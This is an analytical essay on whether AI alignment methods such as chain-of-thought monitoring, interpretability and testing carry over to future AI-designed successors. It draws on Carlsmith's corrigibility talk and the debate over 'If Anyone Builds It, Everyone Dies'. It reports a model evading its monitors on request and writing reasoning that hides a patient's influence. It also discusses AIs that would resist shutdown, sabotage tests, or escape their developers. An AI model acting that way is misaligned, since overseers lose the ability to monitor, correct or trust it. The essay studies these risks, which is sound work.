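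When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, although the gap narrowed when the reasoning was long. Most of the overall drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes none or almost none. In two tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was longer and matched in length. In one of these, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it was given only the actions and output.

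Astra also relies less on written reasoning than earlier models. It could do many more tasks than they could when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought. When a user asked for reasoning that met a particular requirement, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. At that length GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

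It isn't clear how much Astra's architecture contributed to this. The Information, a technology publication, had reported that OpenAI passes tokens through part of the model more than once, as Ouro does. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times does eight layers' worth of processing before it produces any output. Pachocki replied that Astra's depth, counted this way, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If a model's depth doubled from 100 to 200 layers, the imagined plan would require about five written stages instead of ten, so a reader would still have some chances to notice it, but fewer.

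Pachocki also said that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought. This assurance doesn't cover the shorter reasoning, which caused most of the drop in monitorability. Daniel Kokotajlo worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

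OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, some of that drop could be due to the monitor missing more. A monitor that caught 80% of Sol's bad actions but only 60% of Astra's would raise 25% fewer flags for Astra even if both models behaved the same way. That alone wouldn't explain a drop of half, but a company needs to know how well its monitor works before it can interpret a falling count.

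### Three invented successors

Imagine three successors, each unfamiliar in a different way.

The analog Transformer learned from human text and writes out its reasoning. Its designers finished training it separately on each analog device, so each device has its own settings.

The continual learner runs on ordinary chips and learns by gradient descent. It has never been trained on human text. It learned by trial and error in simulated worlds and keeps learning after release.

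The latent reasoner uses the same kind of chips, training data and learning algorithm as current models, but it passes its internal states through its layers many times and writes only its final answer.

| Method | Analog Transformer | Continual learner | Latent reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Works | Works where people can judge its actions | Works |
| Character training | Works | Fails | Works |
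| Reading the chain of thought | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Interpretability | Harder | Harder | Works in part, as today |
| Testing before release | Harder | Results expire | Works as today |
| Formal proof | Harder than today | Harder than today | No easier than today |

The analog Transformer would look strangest to an engineer who opened it up. Each device would differ slightly from the others, so testing one would give only indirect evidence about the rest. Researchers might also have to refit their probes for each device. A proof would need wider margins. For example, if every component could be 10% too strong, the device that computes 2a − b could reach 2.2 instead of 2. People could reduce these problems by testing each device separately or keeping a digital master copy. The system's concepts would still come from human text, and people could still read its reasoning.

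The continual learner might look much more ordinary. A specialist could classify it in a day, and its code might be shorter than a language model's. But it has no language, so it couldn't read a description of an honest character, and it may have no concept that corresponds to honesty. If Byrnes is right, watching kind people wouldn't make it kind either. Researchers could read its internal numbers, but they would have to work out what the features represent without familiar words to guide them, and the features could change while they worked.

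Its test results would also go out of date. If each day of learning had a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous habit, the chance of at least one within a year would be about 31%, however well the system tested at release. The company could save a copy every night and test it before letting it continue, but that would take time and money. It would also have to limit how much the system could learn between tests.

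The latent reasoner would look the most familiar, and most alignment methods would work on it as they do now. The only one lost would be reading the chain of thought. If something went wrong, investigators would have to rely on the model's actions and on interpretability tools, which explain only part of what happens in present models. A translator that turned its internal states into English might help, but people would have to show that the translations were accurate, because a fluent translation can be wrong, much as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was.

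By this comparison, the continual learner would be the hardest to align. Whether the latent reasoner would be harder than the analog Transformer depends on how much its developers had relied on reading its thoughts. The ranking could also change if the analog Transformer kept learning in use and had no digital master copy, because it would then have many of the continual learner's problems.

### Unfamiliar designs and unfamiliar motives

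The table shows which methods people could use, but not what these systems would want. A system can have an unfamiliar design and familiar motives, or the reverse. The analog Transformer might have much the same character as a present model. A present model could acquire strange motives without a change in design if its developers rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Carlsmith's talk is about motives, and responds to an argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, they argue that AI systems built by anything like present methods will have a tangle of strange drives, and that the world such a system would most like contains almost nothing people value. A superintelligence could get what it wants, so they conclude that it would take over and create that world.

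Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but not certain. He showed the audience a model's written reasoning about whether to cheat, which kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions", and said the model could seem like an alien mind that might betray its users. But he thought anyone who counts such cases as evidence of strange motives should also count the many cases in which models behave like reasonable assistants.

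His main objection is that strange motives don't by themselves lead to catastrophe. He compares AI systems to image classifiers, which can mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus. No person would make that mistake, so the classifier is alien in some sense, but it still classifies most new pictures reasonably well. An argument that an alien system would be catastrophic would also have to show that it behaves strangely in the situations that matter, and that this behaviour takes the form of seeking power.

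Carlsmith thinks the argument assumes that developers are building an all-powerful ruler, whose values would have to be exactly right. He wouldn't trust a human in that position either. Developers could instead aim for a corrigible system, meaning one that follows instructions safely and lets people correct it or shut it down. He knows of no argument that a small flaw in a system's motives would destroy its corrigibility the way a small flaw in such a ruler's values might ruin the world.

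Human-like motives might make corrigibility harder. People generally don't let others shut them down, and they dislike having their values rewritten. Carlsmith points out that an AI's situation would be very disturbing for a person, so a system with a human-like character might react badly to it.

An audience member objected that image classifiers don't search for plans. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a small difference between the system's values and ours. A system that considers ten plans will almost certainly miss such a plan, but a system that considers ten million will probably find one and may rank it first. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is concerning. He hoped that developers could train a system to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, instead of giving it a quantity to maximize. But he admitted that a system pursuing a long-term goal might look for ways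 around its own rules.

Another questioner thought that corrigibility would tend to disappear over time. A corrigible system accepts changes to its values, including changes that make it less corrigible, whereas a system that resists correction stays as it is. These losses could add up over a long line of successors. Carlsmith replied that people can work against this, for instance by having corrigible systems help make the next generation corrigible.

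Part of Carlsmith's argument depends on how a successor learned, though none of it depends on what the successor is made of. His evidence that human concepts can shape an AI's motives comes from systems trained on human text, and would apply much better to the analog Transformer and the latent reasoner than to the continual learner. A third questioner described a case close to the continual learner, in which AI researchers discover a brain-inspired architecture that learns as it works, and a company hurries to put it in charge of further research. Carlsmith said he normally has in mind systems roughly within the present paradigm. He thought a fundamentally different paradigm would be "a great reason to be worried" that earlier safety methods would stop working.

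## Whether evidence from present systems applies to successors

Carlsmith worries that a fundamentally different paradigm would make earlier safety methods stop working. Someone could go further and conclude that experiments on present models teach us nothing about successors. The full argument would be:

1. AI systems will design their successors.
2. The designs will be unlike today's.
3. They will be unlike today's in the parts on which alignment methods depend.
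4. So evidence from present systems does not apply to successors.

Much alignment research consists of experiments on present models. If the argument is sound, that work has little value for the systems that worry people most.

### Whether AI systems will design their successors

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between doing AI research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Companies have already delegated most of the research work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic. AI systems also do most of the reviewing. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making has changed least, since people still choose the direction of research and approve releases. But Anthropic rated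 Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and companies expect to complete the handover in 2027 or 2028.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also expect AI systems to do most AI R&D within a few years. They list obstacles including the computing power experiments need and training runs that can last three months or more. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. So the first step, automating most AI R&D, is likely but not certain.

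It also tells us little about what the successors will be like. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), counts an AI as self-improving whether it improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. Chan and colleagues mention new paradigms as one kind of software advance, along with better training data, cheaper training and better management of research. AI systems could greatly speed up progress through these other advances without changing the basic design.

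In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a small trial in which he asked a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. Given one short request, the AI trained a small model without help, then made some improvements when he asked. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, as he expected with so little computing power. Because he had asked for a language model, the trial didn't test whether the AI would have chosen another design.

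### How different the designs might be

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive and pictures AI designs as a family tree. Multi-layer neural networks appeared in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. On this picture, people who say that human-level AI needs a new paradigm should specify which of these will be the last common ancestor of that paradigm and present models.

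He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a* years. The usual formula gives the chance that it lasts at least *t* more years as *a*/(*a* + *t*). The Transformer is nine years old, so the chance that nothing equally revolutionary appears in the next three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that something does. For an advance as big as deep learning, which is 16 years old, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

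This is a very rough guide because each calculation uses only one piece of data, an age. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, and later AI researchers, will shorten the wait. But he thinks companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. An AI system that designs a successor for such a company might have the same reason to keep a paradigm that works.

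A new paradigm could still have a lot in common with the old one. If a successor shared only deep learning with present models, it might have no attention or tokens, but it would probably still be a large network trained by gradient descent. Alignment researchers might lose some methods and keep others.

Conitzer sees three possibilities for how strange a successor's thinking and actions might be if self-improvement doesn't stall. The AI might be a much stronger version of present systems that still works mainly through computers. It might act directly in the physical world, running factories and robots, but reason in terms people understand. Or it might think about the world in concepts that people can't grasp, so that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

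Conitzer doesn't know how anyone could show which of these is most likely. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so much because the participants were imagining different outcomes.

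### Two meanings of "unlike"

A design is unlike today's in the weak sense if an expert can point to a part that no present system has. It is unlike today's in the strong sense if it lacks the properties that make present evidence informative. The argument seems most convincing when someone accepts its second step in the weak sense and then draws a conclusion that needs the strong sense.

Suppose a forecaster gives these invented probabilities for a successor in 2030:

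| Claim about the successor | Probability |
|---|---|
| Some part of its design is new | 95% |
| It does most of its reasoning in internal states | 40% |
| It has never learned from human text and keeps learning after release | 5% |

The 95% claim supports the argument less than it seems to, because a slightly different kind of attention would be enough to make it true. The 40% claim, if true, would threaten one important method but leave many others usable. Only the last claim comes close to establishing the conclusion, and even if it is true, people could still learn something from experiments on present reinforcement learning.

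The third step is supposed to close this gap, so it needs its own support. One reason to believe it is that changes that make a system more capable, such as latent reasoning, can also make it harder to monitor. The designer might also want to avoid monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent in charge of research could steer a company towards the architectures that are hardest to monitor. But companies can refuse designs they can't monitor, and human text remains an easy source of knowledge for any successor.

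The third step doesn't depend on the second in the way the argument suggests. GPT-6 Astra is an ordinary successor to an earlier OpenAI model, yet OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. A company can therefore lose a method without adopting a new paradigm. The method could also survive a change of paradigm.

Even if the third step is true in a strong sense, some present evidence could still apply. A result about one model, such as a low rate of cheating on a particular test, may be out of date after the next training run even if the design stays the same. But the finding that a system learns to cheat when a faulty program rewards cheating could apply to any system that learns from rewards. Evidence about how companies behave under competitive pressure doesn't depend on an AI system's design, although it will become less useful if AI systems take over the companies'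 decisions.

Some findings have held across large changes in design. In 2013 researchers discovered that slightly altered pictures can fool image classifiers, as in Carlsmith's gorilla example. They have found similar weaknesses in many later designs, including Transformers. Training networks on such examples is still a common partial remedy. Biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria made discoveries about genes that also hold for people.

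The biological comparison has a weakness, because people and bacteria share ancestors and biologists already knew a lot about people. Aliens who could study only *E. coli* might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two. Some of their conclusions about intelligent life would be true and others false, and they would have no easy way to tell which.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, wrote that an alignment method must still work on much more capable systems (Taylor et al., 2016). As a partial check, they considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not thinking of a certain strategy. A safety test that works only because the model doesn't realize it is being tested fails this check, even if the model's design is familiar.

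### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Critics and defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book have argued over whether its case needs the four steps. *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, focused on the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She thought this assumed that present AI systems are so different from a future superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything about it. She wrote that most people in the field expect enough continuity for their work to be useful.

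Collier also asked why the book says so much about how present networks work. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI's code themselves and predicted that the AI would have alien values. The book supports the same prediction by pointing out that companies instead grow AI systems through training. She argued that the details of present networks shouldn't matter if the danger comes from superintelligence of any design.

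Replying in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a MIRI researcher guessed that Yudkowsky would call present work insufficient, not irrelevant. He compared the situation to discovering an asteroid heading for Earth so late that, although everything engineers have learned about spacecraft would help, they would have only one attempt to deflect it. He agreed that the work people do on Monday has to remain useful on Tuesday. He wasn't sure whether the first dangerous superintelligence would closely resemble present models, but he didn't think the case depended on it.

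What we already know can apply even if we get only one attempt. If years of work on spacecraft raised the chance of deflecting the asteroid from 10% to 60%, that work would clearly be relevant, even though there would still be a 40% chance that everyone dies.

In the comments under this reply, Clara Collier admitted overstating how much the book relies on an intelligence explosion. But she still thought the book needed a radical break between earlier systems and the first dangerous one. Its arguments that current methods will necessarily fail, she wrote, "rely on those techniques being uninformative about future ASIs" (artificial superintelligences). She would have agreed with a book that said superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She also expected a wide range of AI systems that outperform human experts but can't take over the world, and thought people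 could learn from those systems' failures.

Much of the discussion was about Sable, a fictional AI in the book that works out how to escape its developers during one long night of reasoning. Collier asked why lessons from earlier models wouldn't help contain Sable if it was only a stronger version of them. One of the book's defenders replied that Sable's engineers had made about three major advances, including reasoning in lists of 16,384 numbers, and that this was about as many as between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On this view, the scenario doesn't need an unusually large break from earlier models.

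Sable's developers lose the ability to monitor it because its concepts change. The book compares their monitors to an alarm for thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. The alarm might work on thoughts in English and Spanish, but it would fail once the thinker started thinking about electricity instead. The book also gives a real example of a failure that didn't require a new design. In 2022 companies trained models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around such training more easily by asking in Portuguese. Collier answered that many supervision methods have worked well, so the record doesn't show that future ones must fail.

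With the word "insufficient", the book's case no longer depends on the four-step argument, because a method can be relevant to a successor of any design and still be too weak. But this supports a high risk better than it supports near-certainty, because if present work is relevant, it has some chance of being enough. The MIRI researcher later agreed in the comments that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone.

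In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research found a similar shift in meaning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that the book sometimes says everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and sometimes makes the claim without limiting it to those techniques. He had a lot of sympathy for the narrower claim. But superintelligence may arrive after powerful AI has been in use for some time, when researchers have much more experience with it. The broader claim requires showing that these differences won't matter, and he thought the book barely argued for this.

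### Stability, training and the authors' own position

Another commenter thought Collier had missed a change in Yudkowsky's argument, and separated the problem into two layers. The older layer is mainly about reflective stability, which is whether a system keeps its goals as it examines and improves its own thinking. For example, a system might begin with a rule against deception, decide that the rule makes it a worse planner, and remove it. The commenter thought that enough understanding and careful design could solve this problem, and that its difficulty depends on the architecture. MIRI once worked on architectures meant to make the problem easier to solve.

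Deep learning added a second problem to the stability problem. When a company trains a network instead of writing its code, the network's goals may differ from the ones its developers wanted. The commenter considered this almost unavoidable with present methods. On this account, deep learning changed Yudkowsky's conclusion by making him more pessimistic about solving alignment.

Evidence from present systems would apply only in part to an unfamiliar successor. Suppose an AI system writes its successor as readable code with an explicit goal, somewhat like the partly rewritten Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. Evidence that gradient descent produces unintended goals would then be much less relevant to the successor. But the successor might still revise its goals as it improved its thinking. The AI that wrote it might also have acquired unintended goals in training and written them into the code.

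Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website that their warning is not specifically about language models. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, they write that they discuss language models because that is what currently works, and because these models show how little anyone understands the minds that companies are growing. They think another approach might reach superintelligence first.

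The detailed account of disaster depends on how companies build AI now. *Why does gradient descent matter?* attributes the disaster to the way training works. Developers ask for a new ability and get "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer". This covers many designs besides language models, but not every possible one. For a successor that another AI had carefully engineered, the case for disaster would need to rely more on general arguments about superintelligence.

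### Research on known techniques

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for working on known techniques even though new ones might replace them. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can match human behaviour but uses no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that people would build one. They would then need to align it without any new insight into intelligence.

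He gave several reasons to start at once. The alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as the exact architecture or training rule, so researchers didn't have to wait for those details. Even if every design needed its own solution, they could work on the most likely one. If that design had a 25% chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as productive (1/0.25). Waiting for certainty could reduce what they accomplished by much more than a factor of four.

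Christiano also expected that even an AGI based on new ideas would use many of the same techniques, and so would share some of the same problems. He thought alignment research mattered most if powerful AI arrived soon, which would leave less time for a new paradigm to appear. Researchers at MIRI were more doubtful that anyone could align such a system without understanding intelligence much better. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem is unsolvable, and that strong evidence that this one is unsolvable would also be valuable, because it would give people a reason to coordinate instead of racing ahead.

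The success of large language models has made his bet look better than it did in 2016. But he was writing about the first AGI, not a tenth-generation successor. Automated researchers might produce decades' worth of new ideas in a few years, so the similarities he counted on could fade.

His strategy might still help in that case, because present evidence is most likely to apply to the AI systems that design the first successors. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which misaligned agents influence the training of the next generation and sabotage the tests that would reveal their misalignment. If experiments on present models help people avoid putting such agents in charge, those experiments can affect a distant successor even if none of their results describe it.

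### What happens to the alarming evidence

Collier complained that the book's thesis was "selectively permeable to evidence". She thought the book used facts about present AI when they supported its case and relied on pure reasoning when they didn't. The four-step argument makes it easy to repeat this mistake, because if results from present systems don't apply to successors, the frightening results don't apply either.

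Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a successor will be dangerous, so the odds are 3 to 7. She then sees the result of an experiment on present models. In the table, a reassuring result is twice as likely if the successor is safe as if it is dangerous, and an alarming result is twice as likely if it is dangerous. All the numbers are invented.

| Result of the experiment | If it applies to the successor | If it doesn't apply |
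|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | Odds of 3 to 14, or about 18% | 30% |
| Alarming | Odds of 6 to 7, or about 46% | 30% |

Someone who accepts the four-step argument has to use the right-hand column in both rows. If she dismisses a model's good behaviour in tests because successors will be different, she can't then cite the attack on Hugging Face as a sign of what successors will do. She has to return to whatever she believed before the experiments, which wasn't necessarily that the successor is dangerous.

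She might still have good reasons to worry. Having more resources and avoiding shutdown could help a system achieve almost any long-term goal, whether it runs on a Transformer or on something nobody has invented yet. People could make this argument before language models existed. Collier criticized the book because many of its arguments could have appeared in 2008, but that is an advantage here because they don't rely on evidence that the four-step argument would rule out.

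These arguments have assumptions too. The one about resources applies to systems that pursue long-term goals with few limits on how they pursue them, and developers may be able to build a different kind of system. If experiments on present models can't help show whether that is possible, the worried person also loses a source of support. She could point out that building something powerful that nobody can predict is reckless. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the system will be hostile.

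There may also be some reason to treat the two kinds of result differently. One model that deceives its testers is enough to prove that deception is possible, but proving that all models will be honest would take more than one honest example. This difference helps with a successor only if the successor is similar enough to present models for the example to be informative, and if the four-step argument is right, it isn't.

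### Change in small steps

So far, the argument has compared present systems with one distant successor, but there may be many generations between them. Suppose researchers have 100 alignment methods, and 90% of the methods that work on one generation also work on the next. No single change would look like a new paradigm. But if researchers didn't repair the methods that failed, only 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, would still work after ten generations.

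Researchers could repair some of the methods that stop working. The table compares no repair with two other policies. In one, researchers restore half of the methods that each generation would otherwise lose. In the other, they add five working methods per generation, either new or repaired.

| Generations | No repair | Half the losses repaired | Five methods added each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
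| 5 | 59 | 77 | 80 |
| 10 | 35 | 60 | 67 |
| 20 | 12 | 36 | 56 |

Repairing half the losses only slows the decline. If people add five methods each time, the number of working methods eventually levels off at about 50, where the tenth that is lost is also five. In this example, distance from present systems doesn't determine how many methods work. Two successors could be equally far from today's models, and people could have 12 working methods for one and 56 for the other.

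Methods that fail on a new design can sometimes be repaired. When researchers moved tools from Transformers to recurrent networks, some worked almost unchanged, and others worked after people found out where the new network stored its information. It helps if some of the old methods still work, because researchers can use them to check a repaired one. For example, they could compare the output of a new probe with a chain of thought they can still read. If a company changed everything at once, researchers would have nothing to check against.

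Losses probably wouldn't be as even as in the example. If each generation instead had an 80% chance of losing no methods and a 20% chance of losing half, an average of 90% would still carry over from one generation to the next. But the chance of at least one such loss within ten generations would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The methods also aren't equally important. A company might keep most of them but lose the only one that could detect a certain kind of deception.

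Speed could be an even bigger problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress might become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay at their estimated historical level and nothing else gets in the way. If generations that had been a year apart then came about five weeks apart, and human researchers could still add only five methods a year, they would add about half a method per generation. The number of working methods would then fall towards five instead of 50.

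A company could avoid this by slowing down or by having AI systems do the repairs. Conitzer supports some help from AI but calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". If people hand over the whole job, their last piece of alignment work is creating the AI that does it, and he doubts they could do that well without a clearer idea of what might go wrong. They would at least be choosing the first automated repairer from systems close to present ones, for which they have the most evidence and the most methods that still work.
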